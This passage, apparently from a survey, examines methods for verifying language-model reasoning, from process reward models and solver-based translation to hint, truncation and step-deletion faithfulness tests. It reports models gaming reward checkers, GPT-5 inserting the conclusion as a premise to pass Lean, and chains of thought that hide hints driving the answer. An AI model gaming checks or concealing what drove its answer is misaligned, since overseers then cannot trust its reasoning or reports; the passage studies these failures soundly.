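Gadetsky and colleagues trained a process reward model without any correctness labels. Their training signal was the probability a language model assigned to a plus or minus sign after each step when it read several marked solutions together. The process reward model scored 58.3 on ProcessBench's easiest set and 39.8 on its hardest. The same language model, used directly to judge one solution at a time, scored 49.8 and 26.6. It was a general-purpose model with 14 billion parameters, so its scores are little guide to how the best available judges would perform.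 Gadetsky and colleagues also acknowledge that models trained on step labels may do better at this task.

Developers also use process reward models to reward other models during training, and the model being trained can learn to get high scores without reasoning better. Their paper reports that this ruined one training run in fewer than 50 iterations when a conventional process reward model was the only source of reward. The version trained without labels held up better, but not always. If a developer has trained a model to satisfy a particular checker, that checker's approval is weak evidence that the steps are sound. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues more broadly that a process reward model is itself a learned model, as opaque and as open to gaming as a learned model that scores final answers.

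### SAFE: checking steps while the model writes them

*SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) checks steps during generation instead of afterwards. The generator, the model that answers the question, has to write each step as a single fact with two entities and a relation, such as "Mara – moved to Aldery in – March 2023". A second model compares the step with the supplied passages and the earlier steps. If it finds a fault, the generator gets a diagnosis and guidance, and tries again.

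The checker sorts faults into four types, in a fixed order:

1. Procedural faults, such as a repeated or irrelevant step.
2. Attribution faults, where the passages don't support the fact or the step skips a link.
3. Logical faults, where a new relation doesn't follow from the established ones.
4. A wrong conclusion at the end of steps that are individually fine.

A chain that includes an irrelevant step, such as working out that Mara may vote, would have a procedural fault in this system. In REVEAL, an irrelevant step doesn't make a chain incorrect, so the same sound answer would get different verdicts under the two systems.

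Kwon and colleagues tested five generators on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. Average accuracy rose from 76.7 percent without a checker to 85.6 percent with one. The gain was largest on MuSiQue, where accuracy rose from 63.9 to 75.6 percent. With the newer GPT-5.4 mini, accuracy rose from 86.7 to 90.0 percent, and with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 85.0 to 88.0 percent. These last two results come from 300 questions each, so each gain is about ten questions.

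These scores all measure answers, so they show that the feedback is useful but not how often the checker judges steps correctly. The checker may also be helping to solve the questions. With Llama 3.1 8B as the generator, guidance alone brought accuracy to 85.4 percent, the same as guidance and diagnosis together, while diagnosis alone brought it to only 77.9 percent. Kwon and colleagues trained the checker on questions from the same three datasets, so its guidance may contain much of the same knowledge as a stronger answering model.

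The researchers had also removed test questions whose answers their program couldn't reach through a series of such facts. These made up between 3 and 14 percent of the questions, depending on the dataset. Some were faulty, such as one that asks for the nationality of a film director whom the passage calls Palestinian, where the recorded answer is "Lebanon". But others were sound, such as one that only requires comparing two directors' birth dates. More importantly for contracts, it isn't clear how well rules and exceptions fit this format. The rule "anyone who owes municipal fees is excluded", unlike Mara's date of moving, is not a relation between two named things.

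### Labels from mathematics

PRM800K, Math-Shepherd and ProcessBench contain only mathematics problems, where a step usually has a definite right answer, so a checker trained on them may have learned little that helps with a tenancy dispute. Pisano and Navigli cite work from 2026 in which even leading process reward models struggled outside mathematics, especially with commonsense reasoning.

Their remedy is to generate labelled steps from planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks or moving parcels. A program computes the best plan and grades each possible move on a five-point scale. An impossible move gets 0, a move that makes the goal unreachable gets 0.25, and a legal move that isn't on any shortest route gets 0.75. This produced almost a million steps without human annotators, and adding them to PRM800K and Math-Shepherd improved the checkers trained on the data, both on mathematics and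 on other tasks. The scale also separates steps that are merely allowed from steps that help reach the goal, which a test of validity doesn't do. But like other generated problems, the puzzles don't train checkers to handle unclear terms.

For reasoning over text, the main obstacle may be getting labellers to agree, rather than a lack of labels. *PRO-Step* (2026) uses labels from a language model to train a process reward model for systems that answer questions by searching for documents. Human judgments on 50 chains matched 84 percent of the labels. A second, stronger language model also labelled a sample of steps. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, was 0.82 between the two models' labels on steps that gave an answer, 0.52 on searches and only 0.12 on reasoning steps.

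The paper attributes the last figure to the subjective question the models had to answer, which was whether a step adds useful new information. Reasoning steps also made up only a tenth of the sample. Even so, 0.12 is barely better than chance, and together with the modest agreement among REVEAL's annotators, it suggests that more labels of the same kind would not help much. Narrower questions might help, such as whether a given sentence of the file supports a given date.

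### Checkers that share the model's blind spots

A model that misreads a clause when it answers may misread it again when it checks. When Kwon and colleagues had their generators check their own steps, average accuracy fell from 76.7 to 75.2 percent. Accuracy fell for four of the five generators but rose by almost eight points for Llama. On the stricter measure of exact wording, the average rose from 48.9 to 52.4 percent. These mixed results don't prove that models repeat their misreadings when they check, and repeated misreadings alone would have left accuracy unchanged. For accuracy to fall, the generators had to change right answers to wrong ones, so false alarms must have been part of the problem.

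In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) tested a small model that comments on each of its own steps in mathematics. After training specifically for this, the model accepted 90 percent of its right answers and caught 43 percent of its wrong ones, up from 11 percent at an earlier stage of training. Training can improve self-checking a lot, but this model still accepted more than half of its wrong answers.

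The usual reply is to use a different model as the checker, and SAFE's results support a version of this. Its checker, a copy of Qwen3-8B trained to check reasoning, raised accuracy from 80.6 to 86.3 percent even when the ordinary Qwen3-8B was the generator. Training one copy of a model to check can therefore make it different enough to correct the other. An office that only asks the same model "are you sure?" shouldn't expect that benefit.

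Measurements can also be distorted when two models miss the same errors. Xu and colleagues had no human labels for single steps, so they compared their model's verdicts with those of GPT-5-mini. If both models overlooked an error, the verdict would count as correct. The same could happen wherever one language model supplies the labels for another. Having people check a few dozen chains, as in *PRO-Step*, is a safeguard that takes little work. A solver that works on a formal version of the steps would not tend to make the same mistakes as a language model, but somebody has to produce that version first.

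### Steps that aren't there

An omission like the one in the missing-rule chain leaves a step-by-step checker with nothing to test. Checkers probably do worse on omissions than on false statements, but none of the four datasets has a separate label for a missing step, so the size of the gap is unknown.

Some omissions do appear in the data as errors in a step. In one chain from BIG-Bench Mistake, PaLM 2 has to sort four words. It correctly puts "phone" before "ponderosa" but loses "hypochlorite" when it puts the list back together, and the annotators marked that step as the mistake. Word sorting was also o3's weakest task, which would fit a difficulty with omissions, although the labels don't separate lost words from words in the wrong order. A lost word is an easy case because the question lists everything that has to be in the answer, whereas Mara's question doesn't mention fees.

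Kwon and colleagues tested a different kind of omission. They removed one necessary passage from each question and trained the checker to recognise the gap and write a search query. Accuracy was 44.9 percent without the missing passage and 85.8 percent after the search. This is encouraging for multi-hop questions, where a missing link is easy to see, such as a film whose director isn't given, but reasoning that overlooks an exception, such as the fee rule, can look complete. Every test question was missing a passage, so the result doesn't show how often the checker would search unnecessarily.

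To catch missed exceptions, a checker could start from the file instead of the chain. For each sentence in the file, it would check whether the sentence could change the answer and, if so, whether any step uses it as a premise. In Mara's case, it would find that no step uses sentence 2 and flag the chain. A long contract requires many more comparisons, and the checker still has to recognise that a clause on page 30 applies. But that is a narrower task than answering the question, and a person could review the clauses the checker lists.

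### A chain that passes every check

The after-the-fact chain has exactly the same words as the sound one, so every checker described here would have to give both the same verdict, including an LLM judge that sees only the text and is asked whether the chain is faithful. SAFE ties the answer more closely to the steps by making the generator continue from steps the checker has approved. But the generator still has the question and the passages in its input, so it can still write six correct steps without using them to reach its answer.

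## Translating steps into formal logic

The strictest check is to translate a step and its premises into formulas and run a solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true at once. The step follows if the premises cannot all be true while the step is false. The result does not depend on how fluently the step is worded.

### Mara's fees as formulas

In first-order logic, ∀x means "for every x", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not" and → means "if … then". Someone could translate Mara's file like this:

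```
A   ∀x (TwoYears(x) ∧ ¬OwesJune(x) → MayApply(x))    sentences 1 and 2
B   TwoYears(mara)                                   sentences 3 and 5
C   ¬OwesMay(mara)                                   sentence 4
D   ∀x (OwesJune(x) → OwesMay(x) ∨ NewFee(x))        what owing means
```

Here OwesMay means owing something at the end of May, OwesJune means owing something on 30 June, and NewFee means that a new fee fell due in June. Formula B already assumes that Mara hasn't moved away.

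To test the step "she owes nothing", or ¬OwesJune(mara), the solver adds the opposite, OwesJune(mara), and looks for a situation in which all the formulas hold. It finds one, in which Mara got a new fee in June, so it rejects the step. Someone then has to add the missing premise:

```
E   ¬NewFee(mara)
```

Now no such situation exists. The solver accepts the step, and MayApply(mara) follows as well.

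The solver's counterexample gives the auditor a specific thing to check in the office's accounts. If a June invoice turns up later, the auditor also knows which conclusion depended on its absence.

The solver also rejects the missing-rule chain, because MayApply(mara) doesn't follow from A and B alone. But this works only because formula A mentions fees. If the translator had overlooked sentence 2 and written ∀x (TwoYears(x) → MayApply(x)), the solver would have approved the chain.

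### Who produces the answer

In some systems, the language model only translates and a solver produces the answer. Faithful Chain-of-Thought, Logic-LM and LINC, all from 2023, are early examples. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) uses a typical setup, in which a model turns the premises and the question into formulas and the solver Vampire returns the verdict. In other systems, such as *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025), the model answers in ordinary prose and a separate stage then translates its steps.

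If the solver produces the answer, the answer follows logically from the formulas, and the formulas are by construction what produced it. This guarantees faithfulness more strongly than any ordinary chain of thought, but it doesn't explain why the model wrote those formulas. A model that had already settled on "yes" could write formulas that lead to that answer. Jain and colleagues' select-then-predict pipeline had the same gap.

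*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) looked for this behaviour in GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The models had to translate 303 logic problems into Lean, a language for writing proofs that software can check, and prove the answers. Between 87 and 99 percent of their output compiled. When a model translated and proved in one pass, it usually reported failure rather than force a proof, even when the prompt encouraged a loose translation.

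The results were different when the researchers made the models finalize their translation before starting the proof. In 107 of 909 runs, GPT-5 added a premise at the proof stage. An LLM judge classified 105 of these additions, and in 59 the new premise was the conclusion the model had to prove. Lean's checker accepts such a proof because any statement follows from itself. These additions are easy to catch by comparing the formulas before and after the proof stage.

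DeepSeek-R1 almost never added premises, but it made errors in the translation itself that such a comparison can't reveal. In one problem, a premise about winning at a place didn't quite support a conclusion about winning at an event. The model wrote in its reasoning that reading the premise as being about the event "would make the theorem trivial", and then translated the premise that way.

Translating a model's written reasoning into logic afterwards can show that the steps follow from their premises, but not that the model used them. A chain written to justify an answer already chosen could produce the same formulas as one the model actually followed. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) gives some evidence from real chains that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. It measures detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks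 a random unfaithful chain above a random faithful one, where 0.5 is guessing. Counting the steps that an entailment model found unsupported scored 0.569, and two measures based on premise graphs scored 0.530 and 0.543. All three scored lower than using only whether the answer was wrong, which scored 0.696.

Angdembay and colleagues didn't test a solver, and human labels are an imperfect standard for faithfulness. Still, I see no reason to expect a stricter validity test to detect unfaithfulness much better.

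### How many chains pass

VeriCoT processes a chain one step at a time:

1. A language model translates the step into formulas, adding new vocabulary if it needs to.
2. A solver checks whether the step contradicts what the chain has established, or follows from it.
3. If neither is the case, the language model looks for premises in the question, the document or common sense that would make the step follow.
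4. The solver tries again with the new premises. If the step still doesn't follow, VeriCoT marks it as ungrounded.

One example chain includes the step that Charlie, born in 2005, is at most 18 in 2023. The solver can't derive this until the model adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth.

Feng and colleagues ran the method with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on ProofWriter, on tax law questions from the SARA dataset, and on biomedical questions with research abstracts from BioASQ. The last column of the table follows from the overall accuracy they report.

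| Test | Chains that passed (%) | Right answers among those that passed (%) | Right answers among the rest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2 | 94.1 | 60.8 |
| SARA (tax law) | 15.2 | 87.0 | 78.8 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 25.3 | 84.3 | 80.5 |

The paper calls a pass a strong predictor of a right answer, which is true on ProofWriter. But a pass made a right answer only about four percentage points more likely on the biomedical questions, and about eight points more likely on tax law. A failed check was also weak evidence of a wrong answer on tax law, where 85 percent of chains failed and 79 percent of those had right answers.

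Steps failed most often because the system couldn't find adequate premises for them. Others contradicted earlier steps or couldn't be expressed in the solver's language. When the model revised its chains using the solver's feedback, this mostly helped it write chains that pass. On tax law, the pass rate rose from 15.2 to 25.2 percent, but accuracy rose only from 80.0 to 81.4 percent. On ProofWriter, the pass rate rose by 15 points and accuracy fell slightly.

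Unstated premises were very common. With the search for premises switched off, only 3.3 percent of chains passed on ProofWriter, 2.9 percent on BioASQ and 0.6 percent on SARA. A solver that relies only on the premises stated in a chain would therefore reject nearly all chains, including ones that a reasonable person would approve.

A language model that searches for premises to make a step follow may supply bad ones. On SARA, an LLM judge rated 84 percent of the commonsense premises acceptable. In Mara's case, the model might add "people who have paid their last fee owe nothing a month later", and the chain would pass. The assumption about June would then be on the list of premises, but somebody would have to read the list to notice it.

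*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) runs the solver while the model is still writing. If a step scores too low, the model goes back and rewrites it. With this method, the share of GPT-4o mini's steps on SARA that the solver couldn't verify fell from 33 to 11 percent, and accuracy rose from 60 to 73 percent. With Gemini 2.5, the unverified share rose from 55 to 68 percent, and accuracy hardly changed. Most of GPT-4o mini's accuracy gain didn't require the solver's verdicts. Scoring steps only on whether their premises were consistent and acceptable raised accuracy by 10.7 points, compared with 12.9 for the full method.

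A step can fail verification and still be correct. Without the method, Gemini 2.5 answered 99 percent of the PrOntoQA problems correctly, yet 64 percent of its steps failed verification. These problems are so simple that failed translations probably account for many of the unverified steps.

### A proof of the wrong claim

A solver works only with the formulas, so a mistake in translation can lead to a valid proof of the wrong claim. Suppose the translator turns "at least two years" into "more than two years". Mara has lived in Aldery for two years and three months, so she still gets the right answer and a valid proof. But a neighbour who has lived there for exactly two years, since 30 June 2023, would be wrongly refused. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) points out that when two translations lead to the same verdict, the verdict alone can't distinguish between them.

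Some mistakes are easy to notice. *Instruct, Not Answer* lists missing brackets, which the solver can't read, and inconsistent names such as "like" and "likes", which the solver treats as unrelated. Invented premises and a dropped "for every" are worse because the solver may still return a verdict. In *Draft-and-Prune*, Ni, Liang and colleagues (2026) say that earlier work mostly repaired faulty syntax and that errors of meaning remain a major bottleneck. Their system has the model draft several plans before translating. With GPT-4o, it scored 78 percent on AR-LSAT, a set of law-school admission puzzles.

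There are few direct measurements of translation error. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) reports a manual check of 108 translated steps from proofs about computer programs, which found 90 of them correct, or 83 percent. At that rate, if errors were independent, about 16 percent of ten-step chains would have every step translated correctly. Documents written for people are probably harder to translate than proofs about programs.

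In *FOL-Proof*, Clark and Katz (2026) compared translations by three small models with reference formulas. The models matched the reference on 66 to 74 percent of translations from RuleTaker, ProofWriter and PrOntoQA, but on only 23 percent from a new set of longer sentences, each with 7 to 10 predicates (properties or relations such as "owes"). Of the 3,000 translations in that set, 1,288 were malformed, so a program would have caught them. Another 1,020 were well formed but didn't match the reference.

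Asking a language model to check the translation didn't solve the problem. Clark and Katz took a set of correct formulas for the long sentences and planted one error in each formula in half of the set. Their best judge, a small Qwen model, accepted 99 percent of the correct formulas but also half of the wrong ones. On ProofWriter's short sentences, the same judge caught 98 percent of the planted errors but rejected a fifth of the correct formulas. Larger models may well be better judges, but the difference between short and long sentences suggests that this check may miss many errors in contracts, where sentences are often long.

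Another remedy is to translate the formula back into English, translate that English into logic again, and have a solver compare the two formulas. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett apply this to two Texas statutory codes in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, and use disagreements between the formulas to find which stage went wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the model may repeat a misreading when it translates back. In Clark and Katz's tests with small models, a version of this method accepted 78 percent of the planted errors on ProofWriter. On the long sentences, it rejected nearly all the correct formulas.

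Clark and Katz's remedy uses a hand-built grammar of English and a solver, rather than a language model, to judge each translation. The grammar generates the possible readings of a sentence, and the solver checks whether the translation is equivalent to any of them. The method correctly classified all 2,000 test formulas for the long sentences. When the researchers passed only approved formulas to a reasoning program, every answer was right, but the program could answer only 26 percent of the ProofWriter questions, 70 percent of RuleTaker's and 57 percent of PrOntoQA's, because a single unapproved premise blocks the whole problem. The test sentences follow regular patterns, and each dataset needed its own settings, so these perfect scores are weak evidence of how well the method would work on ordinary text such as a tenancy agreement.

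Some sentences have more than one correct translation. "Every student read a book" may mean that they all read the same book, or that each read a book but not necessarily the same one. Clark and Katz cite an audit in which up to 48 percent of the sentences in such datasets had more than one legitimate reading. Their method accepts any reading that the grammar allows, including a few that speakers would rarely intend.

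### Exceptions, vague terms and discretion

Rules with exceptions are awkward to translate one sentence at a time. Sentences 1 and 2 of the Aldery file would become:

```
∀x (TwoYears(x) → MayApply(x))
∀x (OwesJune(x) → ¬MayApply(x))
```

Then a long-standing resident who owes a fee both may and may not apply. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a solver that doesn't test for contradictions could prove any claim it was given about that resident. Formula A avoids this by building the exception into the rule, but the translator has to know about the exception first, and in a contract it may be on another page. A check that works one sentence at a time, like Clark and Katz's, wouldn't approve formula A, because the formula matches neither sentence.

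Refusals need another decision. Formula A gives conditions under which someone may apply, but it doesn't rule out anyone else, so the solver can prove neither that a resident who moved to Aldery last year may apply nor that they may not. Most people would read sentence 1 as "*only* people who have lived in Aldery for at least two years", but someone has to add that "only" to the formula before the solver can support a refusal.

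A solver does not detect vague terms. It treats "lives in Aldery" as either true or false, even if nothing settles whether the phrase covers a student who spends half the year elsewhere. Translating the same text several times can help to find such terms. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) has a model formalise requirements for medical-device software several times independently, and uses disagreements between the versions to expose hidden ambiguity. If the versions agree, the term may still be vague, since the model may have used the same default interpretation each time. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) reports that the main obstacle for driving law was a gap in the vocabulary available for the formulas.

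Discretion is even harder to formalize. If the office may waive the exclusion "in cases of hardship", a formula can express what follows from a waiver but can't determine whether the office should grant one. A clinical guideline that tells doctors to "consider" a drug leaves the same kind of decision open. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Build verifiable explainability into financial services workflows with automated reasoning checks* (2025), a repost of an Amazon Web Services (AWS) article, acknowledges that the method isn't suitable for subjective decisions that need human judgement.

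### What AWS offers

AWS sells a version of this check, called Automated Reasoning checks, in its Bedrock service. A customer uploads a document of up to 50,000 characters, and a language model extracts rules and variables from it. After the customer reviews and tests the rules, a language model translates each new question and answer into the same variables, and a solver compares them with the rules. According to *VERAFI* (2025), the product implements an approach from *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025).

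Human review of the translated rules makes sense because the rules are the same for every applicant. In Aldery, a lawyer could check formula A once and the office could use it thousands of times. But a machine still translates the facts and the answer separately for each case, and those translations may go unread.

AWS claims that its Automated Reasoning checks detect correct responses with "up to 99% accuracy". It made the claim in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), when the product became generally available, and repeated it in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). AWS doesn't name the test behind the figure in the 2026 announcement, and "up to" makes it a best case. There seems to be no published independent test. A high score for detecting correct responses also wouldn't show how many incorrect ones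 get through.

AWS's documentation page *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* is more careful. It warns that accuracy depends on the translation, and that nested conditions or contradictory statements may not be extracted correctly. A "valid" result covers only what the variables capture. In the page's example, a student says he can hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. The product might call this valid if no variable records whether the note is genuine. Similarly, if Aldery's version had no variable for new fees, Mara could learn nothing about June from a "valid" result.

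## Experiments that alter the steps or the input and watch the answer

An experiment might distinguish Mara's sound chain from the after-the-fact chain, even though reading them can't. A researcher changes the input or the written steps, runs the model again and checks whether the answer changes. Most of these interventions don't require access to the network's internals.

### Hints that the chain leaves out

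Suppose someone adds a line to the top of Mara's file: "The head of the office thinks the answer is no." Without the line, the model answers "yes". With it, the model writes:

> Mara has lived in Aldery for more than two years. She paid her last outstanding fee in May 2025, but the file does not show whether a new fee fell due in June. Without proof that she owes nothing on 30 June, she is excluded, so the answer is no.

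The facts are all in the file, and a strict reader might accept the reasoning. But the model's answer was this strict only after the line was added to the input, and the reasoning chain never mentions that line.

Hint experiments repeat this with thousands of multiple-choice questions. Researchers ask a question, ask it again with a hint towards a different option, and keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option. Then they count how many of the chains in those cases mention the hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces the design to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who planted cues such as a pattern in the positions of the right answers or a suggestion from a supposed expert. The models followed the cues, but their chains contained other reasons for the answers.

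Chen and colleagues applied the design to reasoning models in 2025, using six types of hint. According to Young, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint about 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Chains that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a long chain is not evidence that the model reported the hints it used.

Young repeated the experiment with 498 questions and 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29 percent of those with a hint. The share of the chains of thought in those runs that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so the low rates of 2025 don't hold for reasoning models in general.

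The studies' results may differ partly because the studies use different methods to decide whether a chain "mentions" a hint. Young had three automatic classifiers sort the same 10,276 cases, and their overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On hints that suggest an answer to please the user, agreement between classifiers was as low as 0.06 on Cohen's kappa, which is close to chance. The 50-point spread between models is too wide to be explained by the choice of classifier.

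The result also depends on which text the classifier reads. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the models' reasoning traces but in only 28.6 percent of the answers shown after them. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint and systematically suppress it. The figures don't establish suppression, since a short answer leaves out most of what was in the trace. Mara would get only the letter, so she wouldn't see an omitted acknowledgement, whatever the reason for the omission.

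How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends heavily on the type of hint. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints on logic puzzles and fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. A rate measured with one kind of hint is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would disclose that a surname had affected its answer.

A model can switch to the hinted answer without the hint causing the switch. Angdembay and colleagues collected problems that a model had got wrong and then hinted at the right answer. When they reran the same problems without the hint, the model solved 59 percent. Such coincidences should be rarer when the hint points to a wrong option, and Young also set the models to pick the most probable token each time, which removes most of the randomness. But an office that reruns Mara's file under a different surname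 has to run both versions many times before it can infer anything from a changed answer.

### Cutting the chain short

A hint experiment can show that a chain leaves something out. To find out whether the steps contribute anything, researchers alter the steps themselves.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut off a chain after each sentence, asked the model to answer at that point, and compared that answer with the one from the full chain. In a second test, another model inserted a mistake into one sentence, and the first model continued from there. Each test's score is near 0 if the answer rarely changes and rises as it changes more often. The table shows five of their eight tasks, with accuracy in percent.

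| Task | Score, chain cut short | Score, mistake added | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
| ARC Easy (science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The model could already answer nearly all the ARC questions, and its chains changed almost none of its answers to them. On AQuA, the chain changed the answer more than 60 percent of the time. LogiQA was the exception because the steps clearly affected the answers but hardly improved them, so a gain in accuracy is a poor measure of how much a model uses its steps.

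In one AQuA question, the model followed an altered number in its reasoning chain even though the question still gave the correct one. In the question's imaginary country, 30 percent of people own a television, and 24 percent of those own at least four. The right answer, the share of all people who own at least four, is 7.2 percent. When the researchers changed 24 to 20 in the chain, the model calculated 6 percent, which wasn't among the options, and then chose 4.67 percent.

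Lanham and colleagues also replaced whole chains with dots, and accuracy did not improve over having no chain. So for this model, at least, the extra computation that a longer text allows doesn't explain the benefit of writing steps. Paraphrasing the chain made little difference, so the benefit didn't depend on exact wording. On most tasks, larger models used their chains less than smaller ones, probably because they needed them less.

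### Deleting one step at a time

Cutting a chain short removes everything after the cut. To measure a single step, a researcher can delete that step, keep the others, and see how far the probability of the answer moves:

> step-removal score = average over all steps of | p(answer with the full chain) − p(answer without that step) |

Suppose a chain has five steps, and deleting them one at a time changes the answer's probability by 0, 0, 0.1, 0 and 0.4. The score is the average change, 0.5 / 5 = 0.1, which looks low even though the last step mattered a great deal. If the model had added five sentences with no effect on the answer, the score would fall to 0.05 for the same reasoning. An auditor therefore learns more from the list of changes than from the average.

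These probabilities aren't available for many commercial models, so Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, check whether the answer changes instead. They measure necessity as the percentage of steps whose removal changes the answer, and sufficiency as the percentage of steps that lead to the same answer when shown alone. They tested 16 models, and the table gives some of the results for film reviews and GSM8K math word problems.

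| Model | Necessity, reviews | Sufficiency, reviews | Necessity, GSM8K | Sufficiency, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 98.2 | 8.8 | 80.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8 | 91.4 | 4.8 | 88.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5 | 79.5 | 1.4 | 90.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 35.6 | 40.0 | 92.5 | 6.7 |
| o4-mini | 88.3 | 1.6 | 87.5 | 1.7 |

Basu and Chakraborty divide these patterns into three modes. In genuine reasoning, the chain improves accuracy and individual steps matter. In scaffolding, the chain improves accuracy but individual steps don't matter. In decoration, the chain doesn't improve accuracy and individual steps don't matter. They conclude that the chains of most leading models are mainly decoration, and that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks is what makes steps matter.

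A film review has two possible labels, so a model that guessed would match its earlier answer, or the correct label, about half the time. With a single step, o4-mini matched its earlier answer only 1.6 percent of the time. Kimi-K2.5, when told to answer without steps, labelled 3 percent of reviews correctly, and none in a follow-up with other prompts. Basu and Chakraborty take Kimi's scores as proof that it can't answer without reasoning. But scores so far below guessing suggest that the models often returned no usable label, and that the count treated missing answers as changed or wrong. If so, the results that look most like genuine reasoning may partly reflect a failure of the test.

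The claim about training is also weakly supported. xAI hasn't disclosed how it trained Grok-4's reasoning mode, so Basu and Chakraborty classified its training by the model's behavior, which the training is supposed to explain. They put GPT-OSS-120B among the general-purpose models with decorative steps, while Young lists it as trained with reinforcement learning.

GPT-5.4's low necessity on film reviews is easier to believe, but it isn't much of a criticism. If a reviewer calls a film "very, very slow", every sentence a model writes about it will point to "negative", and removing one won't change the answer. Basu and Chakraborty's follow-up supports this. They wrote artificial reviews with either one cue or two conflicting ones, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story. Claude's necessity rose from 3 percent with one cue to 35 percent with conflicting cues, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose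 from 8 to 28 percent. Mara's case is similar, because the residence rule favours her and an unpaid fee would count against her.

When the prompt told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary, the model wrote about five more steps per review, but necessity rose only from 14.1 to 15.4 percent.

### Where in the chain the answer settles

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupt one step and delete all the later ones. They then measure the margin, which is how far the right answer leads its closest competitor in the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Their measure, normalized logit difference decay (NLDD), is the percentage of the margin that disappears:

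> NLDD = 100 × (margin with the clean chain − margin with the corrupted chain) / |margin with the clean chain|

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, NLDD is 75. If it rises from 4 to 6, NLDD is −50, which means the model became more confident in the right answer after its reasoning was corrupted.

PrOntoQA consists of logic problems about wumpuses and other invented categories. Gemma-2-9B answered 99 percent of them correctly with an average NLDD of −52.5, while Llama-3.1-8B had an average NLDD of 84.3. Two models of about the same size can therefore write similar proofs but depend on them to very different degrees. Gemma can't have remembered facts about wumpuses, so it presumably worked out the answer directly from the rules in the prompt.

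Ye and colleagues also report a "reasoning horizon" at 70 to 85 percent of the chain, after which steps contribute little. They define the horizon as the position where corrupting a step does the most damage, so later steps matter less by definition, and only the size of the drop after it is informative. On GSM8K the horizon is at step 5 of 6, so only one step follows it.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tested longer chains from three reasoning models on hard mathematics, logic puzzles and science questions. They made the model answer after every sentence of its chain and recorded its confidence in that answer. Confidence usually jumped at one sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. In gpt-oss-20b's chains for one set of mathematics problems, the biggest jump was typically 4.6 times the next biggest. Gemma 4 often settled on its final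 answer after 13 to 23 percent of the chain, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 percent.

The part before the boundary seems to help determine the answer. In many of its chains, gpt-oss-20b reached at least one answer there and later replaced it with another. When the researchers altered 20 percent of the numbers in that part, the model kept its answer in only 61 percent of runs, compared with 95 percent when they altered the same share of numbers after the boundary.

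Scalena and colleagues go too far when they call the later sentences "epiphenomenal", with little to no influence on the answer. When half of the later numbers were altered, the answer changed in 28 percent of runs. Much of the later text also consists of rechecking, and a check that finds no mistake may still be a real check even though it leaves the answer unchanged. To find out, the researchers would have to plant a mistake before the boundary and see whether the later steps catch it.

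They also left out every question that a model could answer correctly without steps. This makes sense for their purpose, but the results therefore describe the cases where steps are most likely to matter. They would have left out Mara's question if a model could answer it correctly without steps.

### Unused, or worked out again

All these tests share an ambiguity. If we delete "on 30 June 2025 she has lived there for more than two years" from Mara's chain, the model will probably still answer "yes". It may never have used the sentence, or it may have used it the first time and then worked out the same fact again from the dates in the file.

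The problem is worst for steps taken directly from the text, which are the ones auditors like best. Deleting "She paid her last outstanding fee in May 2025" from the chain takes no information away from the model, because the same fact is in sentence 4. A carefully grounded chain therefore tends to get a low step-removal score.

Corrupting a step doesn't remove the ambiguity. If an auditor changes the date of Mara's move in the chain to March 2025, a model that relies on its steps should answer "no". If it answers "yes", it may have ignored the chain, or it may have checked the date against the file and corrected it, as the office would want.

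Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, try to stop the model from recovering the step. Deleting a sentence from the chain leaves the same knowledge in the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. So they change the weights:

1. The model writes a chain, and a program splits it into sentences.
2. Further training makes one of those sentences less probable. It alters only the part of each layer that earlier research identified as a store of facts.
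3. The altered model answers the question directly, without writing steps.
4. The researchers restore the original weights and do the same for the next sentence.

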